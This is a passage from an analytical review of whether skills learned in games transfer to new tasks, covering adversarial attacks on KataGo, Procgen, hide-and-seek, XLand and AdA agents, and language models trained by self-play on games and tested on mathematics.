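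| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing budget, then won 81 per cent of games against it with another ring attack. The third defence replaced the network's design with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks, so the original design was probably not the cause of the weakness.

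The defences helped somewhat, as later attacks won less often against heavier search and took more compute to train. But KataGo learned to defend against particular rings and did not reliably extend the defence to others, which is a failure of very near transfer. The rings differ in size, location and the shape of the stones inside them, and people can deal with one about as easily as another. One could object that an opponent with unlimited practice could find weaknesses in any player, and that a program no human can beat in ordinary play is hardly bad at Go. That objection would be more convincing if the weakness were subtle.

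Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that meets only an opponent that judges positions the same way is unlikely to correct a mistake they share, because neither will exploit it. They had not tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why different programs have the same weakness. Ataraxos could have such a weakness for the same reason. Niemeijer had only 20 games to look for one, while the adversaries of KataGo had a training run.

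### When the layout changes

Similar problems have appeared in simpler games without an adversary trained to expose them. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues took an agent that had learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen. The agent's score collapsed, although a person would barely notice the change.

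Lauro Langosco and colleagues later showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin, and always placed the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped competently but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Going right and fetching the coin had earned the same rewards in training, so the agent had not learned which one its designers wanted.

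Some rule changes cause no trouble. Ataraxos trained under a rule that declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, and played its match under a limit of 200. Sokota and colleagues found that training with the shorter limit worked better than training with the limit of 200, perhaps because it discouraged dawdling. Their network receives the fraction of the limit used so far, not the number of moves, so 50 moves without a battle count as half the limit in training and a quarter of it in the match. Much of the adjustment therefore came from how the designers encoded the game for the network.

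Procgen, a set of 16 video games that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019, made it possible to measure such failures systematically. A program generates the levels of each game, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of them and test it on others. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did well on those levels but much worse on new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, but in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close. In many of the games, larger sets also improved the agents' scores on the training levels, which suggests that variety can help agents learn.

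An agent that sees a hundred mazes can memorise a route through each, and it earns the same reward as it would by learning to solve mazes in general. With 10,000 mazes, memorising becomes harder than learning to find the way. However, the extra levels only prepared the agents for new levels of the same game. Every test level came from the same generator as the training levels, with the same controls, kinds of object and scoring. There was still no reason to expect an agent trained on mazes to be good at a shooting game.

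### Hide-and-seek and its five tests

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2019, went further and tested agents on tasks with different goals. Teams of hiders and seekers moved around a simulated room with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers earned the opposite, so the game was zero-sum. Neither team was rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers later learned to stand on a box and ride it over the walls.

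Baker and colleagues tested whether these inventions reflect general tool use, as they appear to. They designed five tests in the same simulated physics and trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each. They compared these agents with some that started from random weights and others that had already practised exploring the same world, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Test | What the agent must do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
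|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover and follow a hidden order for locking several boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes onto marked places | Slightly better than both |
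| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as the agent from random numbers, but slightly slower to learn |

This is a good design for testing whether practice helps an agent learn faster, because every agent gets the same new task and the same chance to learn it. But the gains were small, and the last row shows that building shelters throughout training did not help hiders learn to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents reused some of what they had learned about perceiving the world, such as how to keep track of boxes, but could not easily separate their skills from the situations in which they had learned them. A hider may have learned how to shut out a seeker without learning a general building skill that it could use when the reward changed.

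The exploring agent in the hide-and-seek experiment serves as a control because it had experience with the physics and objects but no opponents. On the three tests where the hiders came out ahead, they also slightly outperformed this agent. But having opponents led the hiders to handle boxes and ramps in ways the exploring agent may not have, so the comparison can't show whether their advantage came from reasoning about a rival or from more useful practice with the tools.

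### Millions of tasks in one kind of world

DeepMind's XLand, presented in 2021, used a program to generate millions of tasks instead of relying on a single game. Each task combined a three-dimensional landscape, a set of objects, one or more players and a goal for each player. The program built the goals by using "and" and "or" to combine simple relations, such as holding an object, standing near one or seeing another player. For example, one player might have to hold a purple sphere while another had to keep the sphere out of the first player's sight. Depending on how the goals related to each other, a task could be a conflict, a joint effort or a puzzle for one player.

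The agent saw the world in first person and received its goal in this vocabulary. DeepMind found that training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work well, so the training program kept adjusting the mixture to avoid tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. By the end, the agents had trained on about 3.4 million distinct tasks, made from about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes.

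DeepMind tested the agents on generated tasks held out from training and on handwritten ones, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag. Without further training, the final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve. That range of tasks is much broader than anything AlphaZero or Ataraxos attempted with one network. But earning some reward is a weak standard, since an agent that holds the flag for a moment meets it and may still be a poor player. The agents also often seemed to lack a plan. They moved objects about until the goal happened to hold, then left them alone. This trial and error is useful when the agent can tell that it has succeeded, but it would lose quickly at chess.

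DeepMind also gave the agent a little more training on some difficult tasks. The agent usually improved a good deal, while a new agent given the same training learned little or nothing on most of them. The earlier training clearly made learning faster, and by more than hide-and-seek training had in OpenAI's tests. Greater variety in training is the obvious explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to credit it with the whole difference.

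The successor, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), appeared in 2023 and tested fast learning more directly. Its worlds had hidden rules. For instance, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the wrong combination might make a necessary object disappear. AdA had several attempts at each task. The world reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory, so it could spend the first attempt finding out the rules and use them in the next. Rewarding the agent across a huge range of such tasks in effect trained it to experiment.

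DeepMind kept the network's internal numbers fixed during the test, so any improvement had to come from the agent's memory of its earlier attempts. On 30 hand-written tasks held out of training, AdA often improved within a few attempts, at about the same pace as human players on the same tasks. On some tasks, more attempts did not help, and the comparison with people does not account for the enormous number of tasks AdA had practised beforehand. Even so, AdA is the closest of these agents to a fast learner. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all improved its adaptation.

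The hand-written tasks were new to both agents but were made of familiar parts. Capture the flag in XLand, for example, combines holding, being near and seeing, which the agent had practised in other combinations. In Chollet's terms this looks like broad generalisation, to a wide family of related tasks. Someone who thinks most intelligent behaviour consists of recombining familiar parts will find that impressive. A sceptic will point out that people at DeepMind chose the parts, and that the real world has no predefined set of them.

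### SIMA 2 starts from a language model

More recent work on agents for many worlds no longer starts from scratch. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that DeepMind built on its language model Gemini to act in commercial video games and other virtual worlds. The team tested it in two environments excluded from its training: ASKA, a Viking settlement-building game, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. The earlier SIMA 1 struggled in both. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, and the team suggests that its first performance in an unfamiliar world is approaching that of a person who has never played there.

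The figure of 26 out of 50 counts the categories in which the agent completed tasks, so it is not a success rate of 52 per cent. The larger difficulty is that the ability may not all come from training in games. *SIMA 2* attributes part of the result to Gemini's general knowledge of the world, and the internet has many guides to Minecraft. A language model may well have learned from them that a player needs wood before making a pickaxe, even if the agent has never played the game.

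Measuring what the game training contributed would require comparing SIMA 2 with the same Gemini model, given the same controls but no practice in other games. Comparing it with SIMA 1 can't isolate that contribution, because the agent and its prior knowledge changed together. Practice in other virtual worlds probably did help, at least with handling a camera and a keyboard, which is hard to learn from text. But that doesn't show that the agent learned in those worlds how to plan in an unfamiliar one.

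### What an agent can be asked to do

Agents trained from scratch avoid this confusion, but some tasks cannot be given to them at all. Nobody can ask Ataraxos to negotiate a price, any more than they can give a Go program a geometry problem, although negotiation also depends on guessing what the other side is hiding. XLand's vocabulary of goals cannot express an algebra problem either. These agents' inability to do algebra is therefore not evidence against far transfer, because they cannot be given the problems.

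A team could partly get around this by attaching new inputs and outputs to a trained network and then training the whole network on another task. If a network trained on Stratego then learned to bargain faster than an untrained one, something useful would have carried over. However, the new parts would start with random weights and need training, and the old network might simply be a convenient starting point, as it perhaps was for the hide-and-seek agents. Without these changes, the experiments can detect transfer only between worlds that share senses, actions and a way of stating goals.

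Within such a family, though, the evidence from these agents is unusually easy to interpret. If an XLand agent chases another player in its first game of tag, it learned to do so in XLand, because it was trained nowhere else.

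## Language models trained on competitive games and tested on mathematics and logic

Unlike Ataraxos, a language model can be trained on games and then tested on mathematics, because it receives both as text. However, its earlier training on other text makes any gain harder to explain.

### The forerunner, a game of Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. In their game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without noticing. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it first, but loses if the guess is wrong. A program can find the winner by searching the conversation for the word.

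The two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not reliably follow the rules, so they first learned to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play, learning only from the winner's side of each game. The team mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general language ability. The scores below are geometric means over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

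| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Instruction examples only (best of three rounds) | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Copying GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Copying, then instruction examples | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Copying, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Copying, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

LLaMA gained 3.4 points, but about one of those points came from copying GPT-4. After the copying stage, one round of self-play beat further instruction examples by only 0.5 points for LLaMA and 0.3 for Baichuan, though two more rounds added a little. Similarly, LLaMA's score on LogiQA 2, a multiple-choice logic test, rose from 25.3 per cent, about chance for four options, to 31.0, but instruction examples without any game raised it to 29.2.

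Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two guessing games without an adversary, 20 Questions and Guess-My-City. Both left it slightly below its original score, and the team credits the adversarial element for Taboo's better result. That may be right, but Taboo also covered far more subjects. Its secret words came from the 50,000 most frequent English words, whereas the list for 20 Questions has 168 everyday words. The team suspects that Guess-My-City did badly because its topics are narrow.

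### One model on both sides

Liu and colleagues dropped the copying stage and the instruction examples, so their model starts playing at once. Its only reward is the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation in which two players trade goods that each values differently. The instructions on each turn specify which player the model is.

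After each batch of games, the training program changes the network's internal numbers in this direction:

update = Σ *A*(*G*, *p*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *s*, *p*, *G*), summed over both players and all their turns

Here *s* is the text describing the state of game *G*, *p* is the player whose turn it is, and *y* is the whole response, reasoning as well as move. The term ∇ log π is the direction of change that would make that response more probable. *A*, the advantage, sets how far to go in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. It compares the player's reward *R* with a running average *b* of past rewards:

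*A*(*G*, *p*) = *R* − *b*(*G*, *p*), where *b*(*G*, *p*) becomes 0.95 × *b*(*G*, *p*) + 0.05 × *R* after each game

Each role in each game has its own average reward because one role can be easier to win from than the other. By the end of training, the first player won 62.4 per cent of the self-play games and the second player won 37.6 per cent, so their average rewards were about 0.25 and −0.25 if we treat the three games as one. A win then has an advantage of 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second. A single average for both roles would be useless because the two rewards in a zero-sum game always cancel, which would keep the average at zero.

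In theory, these averages reduce the noise in learning without changing its expected direction. Without them, the noise caused the model's written reasoning to shrink within the first 200 updates from about 2,000 characters a turn to little more than a single word, such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent at about the same time. With the averages, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters a turn and scores rose.

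Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to erratic updates that push the model towards degenerate answers. Self-play probably makes the collapse hard to reverse. If both copies stop reasoning together, each still wins about half its games, so the collapse doesn't lower their average reward. Once the model gives the same one-word answer almost every time, training has almost no other answers to reinforce. In the collapsed runs, the updates did shrink nearly to zero.

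### A Jack facing a bet

A single poker decision shows what the model has to write out. Suppose our player has one chip in the pot, holds the Jack, the lowest card, and must pay another chip to call a bet:

expected value of calling = (0 × 2) − (1 × 2) = −2 chips

expected value of folding = −1 chip

Liu and colleagues print two responses that correctly choose to fold. One lists the cases, fold and call, and gives the number of chips left after each. The other writes the expected values as above.

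The Jack is more interesting when nobody has bet yet. If the player checks (declines to bet), the Jack will lose the one chip already in the pot. A bluff might do better. The opponent holds the King half the time and will call with it. The other half, the opponent holds the Queen and calls with some probability *c*:

expected value of bluffing = ½ × (−2) + ½ × [(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−2)] = −½ − 1½*c*

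This beats −1 only when *c* is below one third, so bluffing is a good idea only against an opponent who folds too often. Against someone who always calls, bluffing with the Jack loses two chips, while checking loses one.

### Larger gains for models with less training

Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks. Six test mathematics, GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects. The table gives average scores for these models and for the models that copied a larger model's winning games.

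| Starting model | Before | After copying games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The result in the first row was not due to luck in training. When the team repeated the experiment with three seeds, the score averaged 44.5 ± 0.5, compared with 39.6 for copying. Doubling the number of copied games did not help.

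For comparison, the team trained the same 4B base model on 12,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. It averaged 46.0, only 1.5 points more than the model that had played games. Game training after the mathematics training raised the average to about 48. The games therefore added to what this amount of mathematics training had achieved, though more mathematics training might have produced the same gain.

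But the gains are much smaller in the last two rows, where the models had already been through further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to follow instructions, and the DeepSeek model had learned to reason at length from the outputs of a stronger model. The DeepSeek model may have had less room to improve, but Llama started with the lowest average of the five and still gained only 2 points. The simplest explanation is that self-play teaches a base model much of what ordinary tuning also teaches, such as staying on the problem, setting out the working and finishing with a clear answer, so a model that already does these things gains little. Five models from different developers are not enough to establish this, since they differ in other ways too.

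Training on a variety of games seems to help little more than training on poker alone. The 4B model averaged 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone, 41.3 after tic-tac-toe alone and 40.0 after negotiation alone. Liu and colleagues describe the skills from different games as combining "synergistically", but the model trained on both tic-tac-toe and poker averaged 41.3, less than with poker alone. Every combination had the same 400 updates, so adding tic-tac-toe meant less training on poker. The full set of three games beat poker alone by 1.1 points, a lead small enough that it may not replicate. Three games may also be too few to show the value of variety. *GameSmith* (2026) tries to remove this limit by synthesising new zero-sum games.

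### Playing Gemini

The same models played six games against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. They had trained on three of them. The other three were new to them: Snake, in which players steer snakes around a grid; Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling a die; and Truth and Deception, in which players question an opponent who knows a fact and tries to hide it. The figures are win rates in per cent.

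| Game | Base model | Trained on tic-tac-toe | Trained on Kuhn poker | Trained on negotiation | Trained on all three | Ordinary instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5 | 56.6 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5 | 24.4 | 48.5 | 16.8 | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Negotiation | 15.6 | 30.5 | 28.7 | 39.1 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| Snake | 7.8 | 28.1 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 25.2 |
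| Pig Dice | 0.2 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| Average | 18.7 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 48.6 | 59.5 | 57.6 |

Game training more than tripled the base model's average, but the ordinary instruction-tuned model came within 1.9 points of that result without it. A developer's usual tuning therefore also provides most of the improvement over the base model.

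Part of the early training must have gone into learning to give usable answers. This is especially clear in Pig Dice, where the base model won 0.2 per cent of its games and every trained model won at least 97 per cent, whichever game it had practised. Practising tic-tac-toe teaches a model nothing about dice, but it does require the model to name a legal move in a form that the program can read, and the base model seems to have been bad at that. At tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, it did worse than a program that moved at random. At the start of training, its tic-tac-toe games against itself lasted 1.69 moves on average. Nobody can win in fewer than five, so most of those games almost certainly ended because a player gave an illegal or unreadable answer. By update 128, the average had risen to 7.63 moves.

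Some improvement remained once the models could do that. The model trained on all three training games averaged 71.8 per cent on the three new games, against 66.1 for the instruction-tuned model. On the training games it was slightly behind, at 47.1 against 49.1, because it negotiated less well. If it had memorised tricks, we would expect it to do relatively better on the games it had practised.

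Liu and colleagues find more specific transfer when the single-game models play each other. The poker model won 91.7 per cent of its Pig Dice games against the other two, the tic-tac-toe model was best at Snake, and the negotiation model was best at Truth and Deception. This fits the idea that models learn about risk from poker and spatial reasoning from tic-tac-toe. But against Gemini, the three models were within two points of each other at Snake and within three at Truth and Deception. The negotiation model won 1.1 per cent of its Pig Dice games against the other two and 98.6 per cent against Gemini. Gemini must have played Pig Dice very badly, so the matches between the trained models are the better test of dice skill. The poker model's lead in Pig Dice is probably the best evidence in the study that a particular skill carried over to a new game.

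### Fixed opponents and random ones

If learning to give readable answers explained everything, the choice of opponent should hardly matter, because a model has to name legal moves against anyone. Liu and colleagues varied the opponent at Kuhn poker and found a large effect on the eight benchmarks:

| Opponent during poker training | Average on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No game training | 34.0 |
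| Mistral-Small-3, fixed | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, fixed | 33.4 |
| The model itself | 43.4 |

Training against an opponent that moved at random failed completely, and the team concludes that the benefit comes from an opponent that improves along with the learner. The team also uses this result to address other researchers' finding that even meaningless rewards can raise some models' scores. Rewards from playing a random opponent depend heavily on luck, and here they were not enough to raise scores.

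This is the strongest control in the study, and it counts heavily against the idea that any practice with the game format would have worked as well. It's less clear that the improving opponent is the reason. Training against the fixed models lowered the learner's MATH500 score from 73.4 to 64.0 in the Mistral run. If the learner had merely stopped learning anything useful, we would expect its score to level off, so something in those runs was harmful. The random-opponent run collapsed, so it is hard to treat it as a fair test of random rewards.

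Early losses could account for some of the failure, since the model trained against Gemini was still winning none of its games at update 16. The team's explanation is that later in the run, when the model was winning 62.5 per cent of its games, it was exploiting fixed habits in its opponent. However, the *x*(1 − *x*) rule for choosing informative opponents gives a 62.5 per cent chance of winning a weight of 0.234, close to the maximum of 0.25, so by that rule the opponent was still useful. In a game with so much luck, though, 62.5 per cent may also be near the best that anyone could do against it. One way to separate these explanations would be to train against a series of fixed opponents of increasing strength, which would provide evenly matched games without being copies of the learner.

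### Three habits found in both places

The team looked for habits of reasoning common to poker and mathematics that could explain how training on one helps with the other. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read samples of the models' written reasoning and named the recurring patterns. It then labelled those patterns in 290 Kuhn poker games, most of them wins, and in 46,792 attempted solutions to mathematics problems. The percentages come from late in training.

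| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |
| Expected-value calculation | 78% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues say that case analysis transfers almost perfectly, while expected-value calculation transfers selectively because few mathematics problems need it. This is plausible, since listing "fold" and "call" separately is the same kind of step as trying *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on in an equation, as their sample mathematics solution does. The patterns also became more common during training, while the mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6.

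But the percentages do not measure transfer, because they do not show how much training on the games raises the figure for mathematics. Case analysis is a standard way to solve mathematics problems, and the model could have used it in 71 per cent of solutions because it had read thousands of textbook examples. Even a rise after game training could have other causes, since any training that makes a model write longer and tidier answers would increase case analysis in both poker and mathematics. The instructions to GPT-4.1 also stated the conclusion in advance, since the request for patterns that appeared in both domains included the words "These show transfer".

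The labels record the form of the reasoning but may not show whether it is sound. Members of the team checked some of them by hand, but two of the six passages they print as representative contain mistakes. In the poker example of pattern recognition, the model holds a Jack and writes that its opponent has held the King in earlier rounds, so "betting might exploit their aggressive calling pattern". But a player with a Jack should not bluff an opponent who calls aggressively, as the calculation above showed. In the mathematics example of expected value, the model calculates the average of a product over all the orderings of six numbers by multiplying the averages of the factors. That step is valid for independent quantities, but two positions in an ordering aren't independent, because a number used in one cannot appear in the other.

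None of this rules out the proposed mechanism, but it suggests that whatever transferred was not mainly strategic. Expected-value calculation, the habit most closely tied to betting, was much rarer in mathematics than in poker, and the habit that was almost equally common in both requires no opponent. A better test would change how often a model uses one of these habits in its games and see whether its mathematics changes too.

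### Rewarding reasoning that looks transferable

*Stratagem*, published in the proceedings of a computational-linguistics conference in July 2026, comes close to that test. It starts from the premise that rewarding only wins reinforces rules of thumb as well as reasoning. A model that folds its Jack because "the opponent bet, which usually indicates strength" gets the same reward as one that lists the cases and computes the expected values.

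The team therefore had GPT-4 grade a sample of the games during training. One grade, φ, estimates how transferable the reasoning is:

φ = 0.35 × abstraction + 0.35 × structure + 0.30 × use of general principles

Each component is 0, 0.5 or 1. "King beats Queen" gets 0 for abstraction, and "expected value" gets 1. The second grade, ψ, is for whether the reasoning develops over the game, that is, whether it deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. It runs from −1 to 1. The two grades modify the advantage from the self-play method:

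new advantage = old advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

If a win has an old advantage of 0.75, with φ at 0.8 and ψ at 0.5, the new advantage is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the model won by rules of thumb alone, φ and ψ are both 0, so the new advantage is 0 and the game has no effect on training.

The first term uses φ to give abstract reasoning more weight in both wins and losses. After a loss with an old advantage of −1.25, for example, fully abstract reasoning gets the whole penalty, while a rule of thumb gets none. φ therefore makes abstract reasoning more common only if such reasoning wins more often than expected. The second term is a direct bonus, added whether or not the model wins. The average φ rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 during training, either because abstract reasoning wins more often or because the ψ bonus encouraged it indirectly.

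The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three kinds of game and also reran Liu and colleagues' method with its official code. Averaging the scores over the eight benchmarks that both teams used gives:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| Self-play with win-or-loss rewards (rerun) | 37.5 |
| Self-play with φ only | 40.8 |
| Self-play with φ and ψ | 43.3 |

The team describes its ablation, which removes one component at a time, as a test of ψ alone. But the second and third rows of the table differ only in φ, so the table gives estimates for both grades, about 3.3 points for φ and 2.5 for ψ.

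These averages depend heavily on a few hard problems. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, *Stratagem* reports that accuracy doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, or from three problems to six. About two thirds of the full method's lead over the rerun comes from the two AIME sets and AMC-23, where the full method solved 11 more problems out of 100. That difference is roughly two standard errors if we treat the results as independent. The gain on MMLU-Pro, from 53.9 to 57.8 per cent, is more reliable because that test has about 12,000 questions. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the grades added only half a point to the score from ordinary self-play. The team also tried five values for the weight on ψ and chose 0.2 based on its results on these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates the final figure.

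Liu and colleagues reported a gain of 10.5 points, but a second team that reran their method with their code found a gain of only 4.4. The second team's own full method, with GPT-4's grades, scored 43.3, which is still below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues reported for the original method. The two setups differed (the second team used a negotiation with two goods instead of five, for instance), and so did the scores for the untrained model on MATH500, which were 73.4 per cent for one team and 65.8 for the other. That difference is larger than the 4.8 points that game training added to MATH500 in the original study. The rerun still supports some transfer from game training to mathematics and general knowledge, but the size of the transfer is much less certain than it appeared from the three matching seeds.

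The method is partly circular. GPT-4's instructions give case analysis and expected value as examples of transferable reasoning, and Liu and colleagues had already proposed these habits as the mechanism. Five human raters, who did not know which model had written what, later gave the trained model 4.06 out of 5 for abstract reasoning and 4.18 for progressive reasoning, compared with 3.24 and 3.08 for ordinary self-play. Their criteria were nearly the same as GPT-4's, so the ratings show that the training produced the kind of reasoning it rewarded. Two other judge models largely agreed with GPT-4, which shows that the grades are consistent but not that they identify what transfers.

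One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A trained model holds the Jack and faces a bet, the decision worked out above, and the paper praises its answer as a formal expected-value calculation. In the model's calculation, folding loses nothing and calling loses two chips. The correct losses are one and two chips if the chip it already put in the pot is counted, or zero and one if it isn't. The model mixed the two methods but still reached the right decision, and a grader looking for the phrase "expected value" would approve its answer.

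The mathematics tests avoid this circularity because the program that marks them doesn't use GPT-4. If encouraging case analysis in poker raises algebra scores, that is better evidence for the mechanism than finding case analysis in both. But the encouragement now depends on GPT-4's judgment of good reasoning, and GPT-4 is a much stronger language model, so the extra improvement may have little to do with the games. To check this, the team could shuffle GPT-4's grades among the games before training, which would test whether it matters which reasoning gets the high grade. It could also have GPT-4 grade solutions to ordinary puzzles by the same criteria, to test whether the model needs an opponent to benefit.

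## What the gains from game training come from

Game training could raise a mathematics score without teaching any strategic reasoning that transfers. Other kinds of reasoning practice might raise the score just as much, and so might games with no opponent. The training might also bring out mathematical ability the model already had, or researchers might have underestimated its original score. Researchers now have evidence on all four explanations, though some of it is indirect.

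### The same teacher without the games

Three games may be too few for a fair comparison with ordinary problems. *GameSmith*, which appeared in October 2026, therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5 to invent more of them within three fixed templates, for placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading goods. In a betting game, the template's code deals the cards, keeps each hand hidden and decides the reward, and GPT-5 writes only the rule for which hand wins. In one of these games, the winning hand is the one whose total is closest to a target without exceeding it.

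Code that runs may still implement the wrong game, so the team replayed pairs of games from the same random seed with the same moves. For example, changing the marks on a board must not change who wins, and swapping the opponent's hidden cards must not change what the first player sees. A second model, Qwen3-32B, wrote each game from its description without seeing GPT-5's code, and the team rejected any game for which the two versions gave different results. To test these checks, the team planted 30 faults in the three original games. The checks caught all 30, but only the comparison with a second version caught the faults that swapped the winner and loser, because those games still ended properly and their rewards still added up to zero. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection. With the original three, they make 29 families, which the team expanded into 336 variants by changing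 the rules, sizes and notation.

The team first trained the smaller models to reproduce the written reasoning and moves of Qwen3-32B as it played these games against itself. Qwen3-32B's developers had already trained it to reason at length. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation. Copying a better reasoner could improve the smaller models' scores whatever task the stronger model was working on.

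The controls measure how much the subject of the training mattered. One group of students copied the same teacher's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems, and another copied its play in the three original games, with the amount of text held equal. A third group copied the moves from the generated games with the reasoning deleted. The scores are averages over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

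| Model | Untrained | Moves without reasoning | Non-game problems | Three original games | Generated games | Generated games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

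Training on the generated games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 17.0 points, while training on the non-game problems, the control, raised it by 15.3. Only the 1.7-point difference, a tenth of the gain, depends on using games. The three original games did slightly worse than the control. The generated games' advantage over the control was larger for Qwen3-8B-Base (3.1 of 16.8 points) and GLM-4-9B (3.3 of 10.8). The team did each training run only once, so the agreement among the three models is more persuasive than any one difference.

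Mistral-Nemo is the exception. It scored 5.8 points higher after training on the non-game problems than after training on the generated games, and training on the three original games left it slightly worse than before. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate science test, fell from 32.2 per cent to 20.1 after the generated games and to 16.9 after the original ones.

The demanding control strengthens the case for the games. Mathematics problems made up 43 per cent of it, and the team kept only solutions that reached the right answer. The games contained no mathematics problems, and nobody had to supply answers to them. Even so, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on the five mathematics tests after copying games and 40.6 after copying the non-game solutions. Keeping only correct solutions may have skewed the control towards easy problems, from which a model learns less, but the result would still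 surprise anyone who expects practice to help only with its own subject.

The advantage over the three original games probably has little to do with opponents, though. On the same model, it was largest in mathematics, at 6.1 points, while the logic and spatial scores were slightly lower. *GameSmith* attributes this to arithmetic, because many of the generated games require a player to add up cards, take remainders or work out bonuses. A worksheet could provide the same practice without an opponent.

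Variety also helped. With the number of examples fixed, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23, and the largest gain came between 4 and 8. With only 4 families, training on games did no better than training on ordinary problems. Adding more examples of the same games helped much less. With all 29 families, about 1,000 examples were enough to reach 62.3, and further examples added almost nothing. This early plateau looks more like the students learning a way of working, such as setting out the cases and checking each one, than building up knowledge of strategy, which we might expect to bring gains for longer.

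The control without reasoning also taught the model not to reason, so its drop to 28.8 does not show that formatting is unimportant. The model gave an answer within the first 32 characters in 99.9 per cent of its responses. The three larger models usually wrote that answer as a game move, even for science questions. *GameSmith* has no control that teaches only where to put the answer, so some of the 15.3 points that non-game problems also produce may come from formatting.

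### What self-play added

The last column of the table is closer to the original self-play experiment, because the student no longer copies anyone. It plays the generated games against itself and learns from the results. With so many games, each one comes up only a few times, so the running averages that Liu and colleagues used to judge a result become unreliable. *GameSmith* plays each selected game five times and compares each result with this estimate:

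expected result = (*K* × *y* + κ × *m*) ÷ (*K* + κ)

Here *y* is the average result of the other *K* plays, *m* is a forecast based on games with similar rules and sizes, and κ is the forecast's weight. The team used κ = 4. With five plays, *K* is also 4, so the average and the forecast count equally. If the other four plays average 0.5 and the forecast is 0.1, the expected result is 0.3 and a win is 0.7 better than expected. The method also subtracts half the estimated value of the current position, so winning from a strong position earns less credit.

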